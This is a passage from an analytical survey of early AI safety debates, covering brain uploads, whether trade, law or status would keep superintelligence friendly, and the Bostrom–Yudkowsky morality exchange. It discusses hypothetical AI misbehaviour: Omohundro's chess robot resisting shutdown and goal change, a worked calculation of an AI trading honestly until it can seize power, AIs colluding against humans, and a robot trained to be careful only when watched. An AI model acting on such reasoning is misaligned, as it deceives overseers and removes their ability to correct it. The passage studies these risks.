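Hanson's article is optimistic. He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. Ordinary people who owned shares, including in the firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. Uploads who could afford to save backups of themselves would be nearly immortal. The crowded copies would be poor, but he did not think they would see this as bad. They would have chosen to be many poor copies rather than one rich person, much as parents give up leisure and money to have children.

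He was not very worried that uploads would revolt. Short people do not rise up and kill all the tall ones, he argued, because another group, such as blond people, might be killed next, and because some of short people's best friends are tall. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade under the same institutions as everybody else, and thought it unwise to treat them as property or banish them to space. He believed a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

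The bioethicist James Hughes called this future a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. When he and Hanson argued about it on a transhumanist email list in the spring of 2006, Hanson replied that he had mainly been making a forecast and had said nothing about a ruling elite. He said the only way to keep uploads' wages high would be to prevent most uploads from existing, with population controls far more draconian than China's.

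Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the change. He said he owned shares in mutual funds and still felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future. Hanson asked whom Hughes would tax and whom he would pay, since a million copies of one person might each be poorer than any human but together form one of the most successful families in history.

Hanson was right that a forecast is not an endorsement, but his article also advises people to accept uploads and does not recommend delay. His advice depends on ordinary people keeping their shares when minds selected for maximising their own returns control most of the economy. Hughes had reason to doubt that ordinary people would keep them, though the basic income he proposed would depend just as much on the uploads' willingness to pay it.

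### Copies that would die for each other

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection might go further and favour what he called superorganisms, whole groups of related uploads whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

An employer could save an upload when she is rested and alert, run a copy of her for a short task, then delete it and start a fresh copy for the next task. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for work that takes less than an hour. Trainers could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupil. Uploads who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, but a group whose members did not mind being deleted could do more work for the same money and outbid other uploads for computers.

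Some people already hold views that would make them suitable. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believed this might not object to being deleted if a copy made the night before kept running. Kin selection among exact copies would also favour accepting deletion.

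In Shulman's most alarming example, two powers have weapons so destructive that a surprise attack would wipe out the other side, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would be horrified by a 90% chance of death. Nuclear deterrence depends on that fear, but a superorganism might regard the deaths as normal turnover and replace the dead with new copies on captured hardware.

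A government could also fill its army and police with copies of one loyal official and replace each copy before it had time to change its mind. There could be one copy for every citizen. Shulman recognized that such a force might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

He thought superorganisms might also make the world safer. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of their own copies to inspect for forbidden weapons, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they took no secrets home. With enough such agreements, governments might be able to stop the competition that was eroding human values. In a blog reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated the paper as further support for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

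Shulman concluded that we might do best to shape the character of the first uploads through careful selection, testing and cultivation. Doing so would give up part of the original argument for this route, since somebody would again be choosing a superintelligence's values. Choosing a person is still easier than writing a moral theory in code, and people have long experience of judging one another, though not of judging candidates who can make a million copies of themselves.

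Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg were more concerned with the conditions in which uploads arrive. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), they concluded that it would probably be safer to have uploads sooner, because slower computers would make their effects more gradual. Hanson had also argued in 1994 that delay would make the change more sudden. With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more uploads at the start.

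Eckersley and Sandberg thought that much would depend on computer security. If owners could protect their processors, uploads would be comparatively safe, but if computing time were easy to steal, uploads could upset the balance of power between countries. Hanson had imagined the worst case for an upload, in which pirates steal one copy and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves. An upload's good character would not protect anybody if a criminal or a hostile government controlled the computer. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and open-source software, on the assumption that computers can be made secure.

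### The danger of getting halfway

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom worried that research on uploading might lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone could make a faithful upload, because scientists could build such an AI while understanding only part of how the brain works. Salamon described the same difficulty. Uploading needs fast hardware, good brain imaging and a science of how neurons compute, and progress in all three also helps people who want to build brain-like AI.

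Building an AI from the brain's methods is easier than uploading a person. The AI builders need only enough of those methods to make a machine intelligent, whereas a faithful upload also needs whatever produces affection, guilt and pity. An uploading project that stops halfway might therefore produce a new kind of intelligence without the human motives that were the reason for the project.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this argument at length. Its author believes that a true upload would be mostly aligned (its goals would largely agree with ours) and well worth the risk, but that solving only 5% to 95% of the problems on the way there would be "quite bad". Scientists who cannot measure some part of the brain will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, which finds something that works whether or not a brain does it that way. The result might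 be just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else.

The essay cites Flourish, a company with 500 million dollars and a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's slow progress. One reader who discussed *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, mostly agreed but defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections. Supporters of connectomics argue that such maps would reveal more about what drives the brain than about how it learns.

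AI builders have kept making progress, mostly without copying the brain in any detail. Bostrom's worry about half-finished brain research would matter most if they were stuck and needed help from neuroscience, so that research looks less dangerous now than it did in 2014. However, their progress also makes it less likely that uploads will arrive in time to help.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

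*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay that relies largely on the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report, describes how far brain emulation has progressed. Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades. The most advanced simulation of it reproduces basic movements, but it cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm. Researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly in 2024 and have had some success simulating particular circuits, though not the whole animal. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain in this way.

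A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections. Microscopes need a resolution of about 15 billionths of a metre to pick out each connection. The essay estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff.

Even a perfect scan would not be enough, because a brain's connections change as it works, and scientists do not know the rules by which they strengthen, weaken and disappear over hours and days. Most simulations keep the connections fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory.

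Mistakes in these rules could undermine the safety argument, because nobody could assume that a faulty upload had kept the original's good intentions. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences already affect people's feelings and memory. The essay suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble somebody who had taken a drug for years, recognisably the same person but with a different personality. It also warns that the upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

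Max Schons gives an optimistic timetable in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Asimov Press article that accompanied the 2025 report. If researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing model of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about a billion dollars. The first human brain model might follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. In an older forecast, which Hanson discusses in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Sandberg gave an even chance of uploads by 2059 if they are possible at all, and a 10% chance before 2040.

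The first uploads would also be expensive to run. The 2026 essay estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and could run at most about five times faster than a brain. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would amount to 20 years instead of 4,000. At those prices, the number of copies of Hanson's lawyer could not double every month, so the selection he described could not happen until computing became much cheaper.

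Some people still propose uploading as a way to make AI safe. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion of one such plan, proposed by a researcher known online as davidad. The organiser, who invited Sandberg to take part, called the plan "huge if true" but had found that few people seemed to know about it. Schons wants brain emulation mainly for scientific reasons, such as studying disease and consciousness.

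The 2026 essay considers three ways uploads might make AI safer. Fast copies of trusted people could work during a crisis, an upload could be gradually improved into a superintelligence with human values, or researchers could study an upload to learn what human values are. The essay argues that all three are weak because AI will probably arrive before uploads and do the same work far more cheaply, and because researchers can study human values by talking to living people. It also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would remain trustworthy in circumstances so unlike any that person had known.

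The author thinks uploads could matter if governments agreed to stop AI development long enough to build them. The essay gives a 10% chance that uploads would be useful even then, and a 10% chance that politics would allow such a halt if they were, or 1% for both. These figures are guesses, but the timing problem does not depend on them. The author expects the first human upload to take at least six months, and quite possibly more than a year, even with a superintelligent AI's help, because laboratory neurons need time to mature and scientists would want to test the method on mice. People would therefore have to decide whether to trust the AI before an upload could advise them.

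## Would trade, reputation or the wish for status keep a superintelligence friendly?

A machine without human sympathies might still treat people well if it benefited from doing so. Most shopkeepers do not love their customers but still give them what they paid for.

Some early optimists expected a selfish AI to cooperate because cooperating would benefit it. Others thought people would keep buying only AIs that served them, so the market would eliminate bad ones regardless of what the machines wanted. An AI might conceivably also want people to think well of it.

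### Hanson and Yudkowsky on selfish AIs

Robin Hanson argued for years that cooperation would be worthwhile. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts ("foom" was their word for the sudden improvement).

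Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic models were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economists' models ignore human nature. The simplest of these models contain selfish agents who live forever, know everything and make no mistakes. Hanson wrote that, to a first approximation, an economist cannot tell whether such agents are AIs or people.

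Yudkowsky had also written that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that such creatures would need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant selfish beings with human attention spans, who cannot watch everyone they deal with. Selfish AIs, he said, could monitor all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers. He expected them to cooperate with one another extremely well, which frightened him because they could easily agree "to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". By this point both men accepted that selfish AIs could keep the peace among themselves, but they disagreed about whether that peace would include humans.

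Hanson expected future beings to honour only some old claims. He noted that we don't let a few firms own every word and charge for its use, partly because nobody would enforce such a system. He thought a law that gave most future income to a few "ancients" (survivors from our time) would fail in the same way. He expected that more limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, would probably survive because future people would need them to keep the peace. Even ancients who produced nothing would then receive a tiny share of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on.

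Yudkowsky asked Hanson to describe how a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. The question mattered because AIs that could discard our large claims could presumably discard our small ones too. An AI could also use land and sunlight, whereas it would gain little by stealing the ownership of a word. A reader called Cameron commented on *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, one of Hanson's posts in the debate, that counting on human property rights in the long term seemed like science fiction.

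### Choosing a country to retire to

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) reported asking his undergraduates what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop that week, about two dozen experts were happy to have impressive robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something.

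Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want a place with good things to buy, a demand for their skills and little crime. They would not look for stupid and sickly inhabitants, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Somebody choosing a place to retire would worry less about the demand for skills. Hanson thought people would be in much the same position as retirees once robots became vastly more capable than humans. People would have little to sell, but they could live comfortably on their property if the robots respected it. He thought the robots would have reason to respect it if they used the same law among themselves.

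One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Another argued that if engineers could make a robot obey the law, they could give it other good values too. Hanson's case is strongest if nobody has to make robots value the law, because robots need the law to protect themselves from each other.

The comparison with retirement overlooks that pensions are fairly safe partly because the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day, and many have elderly parents. An AI will never become human in the way that a worker becomes old.

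Hanson wrote in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today and secure property rights tomorrow could ensure the survival of many descendants, because interest rates have long been high. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $131,500 in a century, if the account is still honoured. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal was AI systems that provably keep benign values and pass them on to their successors. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thought it would be far easier for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. This would be easier, but enforcing the contracts would depend on courts run by the younger generation.

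### Hall, Waser and the advantages of honesty

In *Ethics for Machines*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2000) tried to show that morality itself was an advantage. He described moral codes as sets of rules that spread because the societies that followed them prospered. Groups that could merge their codes gained from trade and security, which favoured including more people as long as competition for resources was not too great. He advised against instructing machines to favour humans, because a cleverer machine would find a way round such instructions. He wanted to give robots a universal ethics that would be as valuable to them as to us.

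In the Foresight Institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Peter Voss accused Hall of confusing description with prescription. By Hall's account, a moral code helps the group by getting individuals to act against their own interests, and people have an evolved capacity for absorbing such codes. A selfish AI without that capacity could accept all of Hall's history and still cheat.

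Hall put more weight on self-interest in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. In one chapter, "The Age of Virtuous Machines", which is also available separately, he wrote that lying, cheating and stealing are profitable "only in the very short term". He argued that an AI that expects to live forever has an unlimited future to lose, and that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". He also cited World Bank figures that put total wealth in rich countries at about $439,000 a head. Only 2% of this was farmland, minerals and other natural resources, and another 17% was factories, roads and the like. Nearly all the rest lay in education and good institutions. A conqueror who seized all the physical assets would therefore get less than a fifth of the wealth and might ruin the remainder. This is a good reason for one human society not to plunder another, but a superintelligence would have little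 use for our education and might want only the physical assets.

Hall's other argument rested on the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets, Joe spends his making eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all of them. You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work, when making them himself would have taken 12 hours. You gain from trading with Joe even though you are better at making both things, so Hall concluded that AIs would always benefit from trading with us.

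The example assumes that Joe keeps his workshop. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading is better than robbing them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with numbers. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and exchanges it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

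Hall knew that his argument might fail if the differences in power became too large. He wrote that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, and that an early lead in the race for resources could remove the pressure to return favours. He thought it most likely that a decade would pass between the first truly general AIs and AIs much more capable than people, which would give everybody a chance to establish good habits. But if AIs cooperate only because it benefits them, those habits may not last once it stops benefiting them.

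Mark Waser went further in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008). He argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning that intelligent beings tend to end up behaving ethically from many different starting points. His evidence included the growth of cooperation in evolution and human history, and its economic benefits. But the beings in that history needed each other, and kings did not always become kinder to a nobleman once they no longer needed his soldiers.

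### Trade or seizure

A made-up example shows what the argument from trade needs. An AI can trade with people and gain 1 unit a year, starting now, and it counts each year's income as worth 95% of the previous year's. Honest trade is then worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

Alternatively, the AI can try to seize everything people own. This is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because nobody will trade with it again. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 10, which is less than the 20 it would get from trade. With a 50% chance, the attempt is worth 50, which is more than trade. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of success passes 20%.

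Good law can raise that threshold. If a failed attempt also brings a penalty of 50, the AI should trade unless its chance of success is above about 47%. Courts and police also make success less likely.

Patience helps less than Hall thought. If the AI counts each year's income as worth 99% of the previous year's, honest trade is worth 100, and a gamble for a fixed prize of 100 is no longer attractive. But a prize of land and power stations goes on producing income. If it yields 5 a year and was worth 100 to a less patient AI, it is worth 500 to the patient one, which should still attack if its chance of success is above 20%.

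The AI may also expect to become stronger. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success now and will have a 90% chance in ten years. The AI can trade honestly for ten years, giving the people it deals with no cause for complaint, and then attack. The trade is worth about 8 today and the attack about 54, for a total of 62, which is three times what the AI would get from staying honest. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful.

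A superintelligence's concern for its reputation would protect humans only if those it had to deal with after attacking humans cared about the attack. Other AIs might shun a partner that broke its contracts with AIs but not care how it had treated humans, just as eating chicken doesn't hurt a banker's credit.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) explained why even an AI with a harmless goal might come to do this kind of calculation. It defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced AI unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of the argument in Memphis that March, and the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

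Omohundro's example was a robot that only wants to play chess. Without careful design, he said, it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play if somebody turns it off, so it will try to stop them. More computing power and energy would help it play better, so it will try to get them, and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to others. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it will also try to prevent that.

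These wants are instrumental, meaning the robot has them only because they help it get something else. Chess is its terminal goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Nick Bostrom later defended the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis.

Omohundro also expected AIs to become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles and end up no better off, and a clever opponent can exploit such preferences to take their money. An AI that can rewrite itself will want to remove such weaknesses. He thought that, in the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

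Hanson's models assume the same sort of agent as Omohundro's account but differ about its circumstances. Omohundro's chess robot will pay for its electricity only when stealing it is too risky. It may even cultivate an unpleasant reputation. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the observation that an AI might give itself a desire for retribution, and let its rivals see it, to deter them.

### Many AIs under one law

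Hanson thought seizure would be too risky if there were many powerful AIs and none could defeat the rest. He doubted that one AI would get far enough ahead to do so. He read Yudkowsky's story as requiring an AI to become over 10<sup>20</sup> times more capable in about a week, far beyond anything most AI researchers or growth economists would expect. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would work just as well if the rise took two years. Hanson said that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

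If there are many AIs, the law might protect people whom no AI cares about. Hanson made this claim, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author at first found it unlikely, explains how it could work. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law is in effect a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked, so anyone strong enough to rob the weak has to face somebody stronger.

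A majority could still agree to break the promise and rob a minority, but this would be hard to organise for two reasons that don't depend on human kindness. First, the plotters have to approach others before they have the numbers to win, and anyone they approach may report them. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, a plotter who needs two allies will keep the secret 98% of the time, but one who needs 500 will keep it less than 1% of the time. Second, those who join have to consider that they might be in the next minority if the robbery succeeds.

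The essay admits that sympathy may be part of what protects people from being robbed in human societies. Its author suggests looking at people whom the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities, and believes the law usually protects them to some extent, but has not studied the matter closely. History includes plenty of worse cases. European settlers in the Americas, for example, often respected one another's title to land they had taken from people outside their legal system.

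That happened across an obvious dividing line, the danger the essay stresses most. When everyone can see where the law might stop applying, each robber can expect others to join in, and nobody on the safe side has to fear being next. The author therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, all under the same laws, with much friendship and trade among them. Moravec's robot companies, with their special laws and no votes, would have made the line very clear.

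Yudkowsky's remark about source code makes conspiracy look easier, because AIs that can read one another's intentions could join a plot without fear of betrayal. But the same openness would help the authorities find plotters early, so a lot depends on who is allowed to read whose code. A small number of powerful AIs would worry Hanson's side too, since a secret is much easier to keep among three plotters than among 500.

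Hanson had wanted machines to live under the same institutions as people since his 1994 article on uploads. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make a related case in the *Virginia Law Review*. They argue that under present law humans and AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make many small deals, and each side would have a reason to keep the peace so that the deals could continue.

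The made-up example shows why ownership might matter. An AI that cannot keep anything it earns gets nothing from trade, so even a 10% chance of successful seizure is worth taking. Giving it rights raises the value of trade from 0 to 20. But the property it acquires may also make it stronger, and if that raises its chance of success above 20%, the rights will only have delayed an attempt at seizure.

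### Would customers choose safe machines?

In May 2007 Brent Allsop invited members of the Extropians' email list to sum up their views on AI. In *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, Wallace (2007) argued that the dispute about Friendly and unfriendly AI rested on anthropomorphism. He said people kept imagining a mind with a will of its own, whose motives they would have to trust, and he thought professional engineers would never have a reason to build one.

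Russell Wallace compared AI to an F-22 fighter, which flies much faster than a bird but cannot feed, repair or reproduce itself. Nobody trying to build a good fighter would want to add those abilities. He expected AI to be lopsided in the same way. Computers already did arithmetic about a quadrillion times better than people and were hopeless at almost everything else.

He also denied that a program has an intelligence score of its own. He argued that it can only be more or less intelligent at a particular job, and that people run the world those jobs come from. Each new version would therefore have to be more useful to people than the last. In his view, an AI would be an extension of the human mind, and asking whether it was Friendly would be no more relevant than asking whether it was "bearded or clean-shaven".

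Lorrey and Moravec had also relied on markets, but unlike Wallace, they expected machines to have wants of their own. Wallace's argument explains quite well why companies do not sell machines that attack their owners, but it gives less reason to expect that the machines won't harm other people. A buyer may want a machine that helps him cheat his competitors or kill his enemies, and Hall expected corporate AIs to be "aggressive, opportunistic, and selfish" for this reason.

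Buyers can also judge an AI only by the behavior they see. Omohundro's robot might be the best chess player on the market for years before its owner tried to switch it off and learned about its other tendencies. Wallace thought that developers would have to understand an AI to improve it, and would confine methods they did not understand to isolated modules, which would have made hidden tendencies easier to find. Developers instead built their most capable systems as very large neural networks that they only partly understand, and customers bought them because they were useful.

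An AI's usefulness also does not keep people in charge indefinitely. Two of the most useful jobs an AI could do are designing better AIs and deciding which jobs need doing, and competing firms would have good reasons to hand over both. Wallace's humans would then be in the loop only by paying for the work.

### Wanting to be admired

There is little record of anyone arguing that a superintelligence would behave well because it wanted people's regard. None of the works by Hanson, Hall, Waser or Wallace discussed above relies on this idea, which may have been more of a background assumption than an argument anyone defended. In a 2008 reply to a critic, Hanson suggested that economists might know how behaviour would change "without status or luxury desires", so he was willing to consider AIs that had neither. Yudkowsky and his colleagues dismissed the idea of machines resenting their low status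 as science fiction.

Hall considered giving AIs a concern for status and opposed it. He thought the pecking order had once helped humans survive famines. If a group shared too little food equally, everyone might starve, whereas a clear ranking meant the lowest would die without a fight. This works only if people have very strong feelings about rank and authority. Hall blamed the same feelings for slavery and for the obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people followed a scientist's orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. He thought markets shared out resources better and that AIs could do without a pecking order.

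A wish for status can produce good behaviour, as when people give to hospitals partly to get their names on the wall. But status is relative, and if ten machines all want to be the most admired, nine will be disappointed however well everyone behaves. Some of the nine may try to do better, but others may find it easier to damage the winner. A machine that wanted status would also have reason to resent taking orders from slower and more ignorant beings, as Zero Powers had imagined in 2000. It would have similar reason to resent being made short and stupid, which is how Hanson's students wanted their robots.

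A superintelligence might not want our regard. People mostly seek the good opinion of those they look up to, or at least regard as equals. A teenager may copy an older student's clothes and ignore what his parents think of them. A superintelligence might care more about the opinion of other superintelligences, and the wish for status would then make it treat people well only if the others approved of that. Even if it wanted human admiration above all, it could get it by flattering us or controlling what we know, which might not be good for us.

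### How approval becomes pride

Some people behave well even when nobody is watching, such as those who return wallets they find on empty streets. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motives, has proposed an explanation that starts from the wish for approval. He calls the mechanism Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025).

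He thinks the brain learns from many built-in reward signals, including Approval Reward. It is strongest when you and another person are paying attention to each other. You feel good if the other person seems pleased and bad if they seem unhappy, so you learn to want them to like you and what you do.

The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. You get a small reward for keeping a rule she admires, even though she will never know. Byrnes believes this happens to most people thousands of times a day. They experience it as pride and come to see the rule as their own. He also uses it to explain how people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car has to wait months for it, but can feel proud of saving this evening.

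Byrnes argues that rewarding a robot for obedience would not have the same result. If its owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed it following the rules, Byrnes says, the robot would develop something like a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive and ruthless streak.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot handles 100 parcels a day and its supervisor sees 30 of them. The robot gets 1 point each time he sees it being careful, and loses 0.2 points for the extra effort on each parcel it handles carefully. If it is careful with every parcel, it scores 30 − 20 = 10. If it is careful only while he is looking, it scores 30 − 6 = 24. The training therefore favours a robot that tracks when it is being watched and is careful only then. A human worker who got 0.3 points of pride from each parcel handled carefully in private would gain 0.1 points on each after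 subtracting the effort, and so would stay careful when unwatched.

The robot's reward depends on what its owner sees, while the worker's depends partly on the worker's own thoughts. Byrnes compares this to having a mind-reader in one's head who approves or disapproves of wishes as well as actions. This is how someone can want a cigarette and also wish they didn't. It also gives people less reason than Omohundro's robot has to protect their current goals, because they can feel proud of changing their minds if their friends admire that.

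Whether Approval Reward made an AI kind would depend on whose approval it wanted. The signal makes people follow the standards of their friends and idols, and some people have admired terrible idols. Byrnes also traces credit-seeking, blame-avoidance and status-seeking to this signal, so an AI with it might show the faults of ambitious people as well as their sense of honour. The theory is still uncertain. The groups of brain cells that he thinks produce the signal are hypothetical, and he says that nobody has worked out all the details even in humans.

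Byrnes leaves open whether language models have acquired a lasting wish for status by imitating people. He is much more confident that AIs that learn mainly from rewards will lack it unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function, which he says they do not yet know how to do. Even if they learned how, the AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people whose good opinion it needed.

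## Does greater intelligence bring greater morality?

While Yudkowsky was telling Lorrey that machines would not inherit human kindness, he still hoped they could act morally without it. Since about 1997 he had thought that right and wrong might be matters of fact, which a superintelligence could discover and act on.

This belief fitted his criticism of the arguments from human nature. On 2 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) told Paul Hughes, another member of the Extropians' list, that he did not trust "the built-in human goal system", which he considered a leftover from hunter-gatherer tribes. He said anyone who put survival first was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". If evolved motives are that arbitrary, a machine may be better off without them, provided there is a true morality for it to find.

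### Bostrom and Yudkowsky, December 1998

Yudkowsky, then 19, had argued that nobody knows what objective morality requires, and that people should create a superintelligence because it could find out. On 4 December, Bostrom replied that people already know some moral truths. He said that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He also thought it might be morally better if the people then alive survived the Singularity. If a year's delay would greatly improve their chances, he felt fairly sure that waiting would be right.

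Yudkowsky answered that he did not know that torture was wrong, but he put the probability that it was "not right" at 90% or more and said he would cheerfully shoot such a torturer. He also said he would not grossly violate ordinary morality to bring about the Singularity, because for him the ends could not justify the means. But he saw no need for humans to settle whether they ought to survive. He thought that if keeping humans alive was moral, superintelligences would conclude this too and act on it.

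He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences did not follow morality at all, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". If that test went badly, nobody would be left to learn from the result. He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

They also disagreed about whether evolution discredits our moral beliefs. Bostrom thought it did not matter if human morality was an arbitrary product of our history, since the laws of physics may be arbitrary too and are no less real. Yudkowsky feared that human morality was worse than arbitrary and might be wrong. He rewrote Bostrom's argument as a defence, 500 years earlier, of the opinion that the Earth is flat. (Educated people in 1498 knew that it was round, but an earlier date would do.)

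The parody shows that a belief can come naturally to people and still be false. But people learned the shape of the Earth from the evidence of shadows, ships and eclipses, and Yudkowsky could not say what would serve as evidence about morality. That afternoon, Hal Finney asked him how to pick out one absolute morality from an infinite number of possible ones, and whether one really existed. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, but he hoped there was an explanation at a level of understanding that would make humans look like goldfish.

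Bostrom then raised the most important objection, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a reply on 6 December. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and Bostrom did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was prepared to accept that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was a separate question. He therefore wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives and link these to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

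Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program the AI to seek correct answers, including moral ones, rather than give it answers its makers had chosen. He asked what would happen if the makers chose badly, or if two of the values they built in conflicted. The AI might try to remove the source of the conflict, which he thought would be very dangerous.

He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". He argued that an AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for billions of years but forbid them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom, leaving them to scream endlessly, and said he would prefer a quick death.

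Yudkowsky's more general worry was about whether errors in an AI's first version would cancel out or build up as it kept improving itself. An error that grows by 10% with each rewrite will be about 117 times its original size after 50 rewrites, while one that shrinks by 10% each time will be about 0.5% of its original size. He hoped that the search for correct answers would make errors shrink, and feared that arbitrary values would make them grow. Errors of fact would plausibly shrink, because if an AI is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridges will collapse. It is less clear what would correct an error about good and evil, because an AI that values the wrong thing will use that same value to judge any proposed change, and may find nothing to correct.

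Yudkowsky objected on moral as well as practical grounds to Bostrom's wish to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans whether or not morality required it. He thought this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, and more certainly evil. In a message to Hughes, which Hughes quoted the same day, Yudkowsky said he would leave the decision to superintelligences even if he knew that it would result in our death. Hughes asked whether he would also agree to join the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other species into a collective mind. The Borg have far better technology than we do, but Hughes saw no reason to count that as moral progress.

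Bostrom (1998) replied to Yudkowsky on 7 December. He proposed defining a moral system that valued our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, and then giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Its intelligence would help it work out how people had meant the system to apply in particular cases. Yudkowsky had asked about getting it wrong, and Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought builders could reduce the risk with safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision.

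The clause would still require somebody to define who counts as a human descendant. If copies of an upload count, Robin Hanson's contract lawyer could have enough copies to win every election.

Bostrom also had an argument that did not require him to know the true morality. Even if favouring humans was slightly wrong, he said, people want to survive, and nobody could reasonably ask them to engineer their own martyrdom. He added that the universe has enough resources to keep a few inefficient humans, and that if human life turned out to have great moral value, destroying it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. This was a good reply to Yudkowsky, who had told Hughes that he gave only a 40% probability to human awareness being a good thing. Even a 40% chance of so great a loss would justify using the few resources needed to keep people alive.

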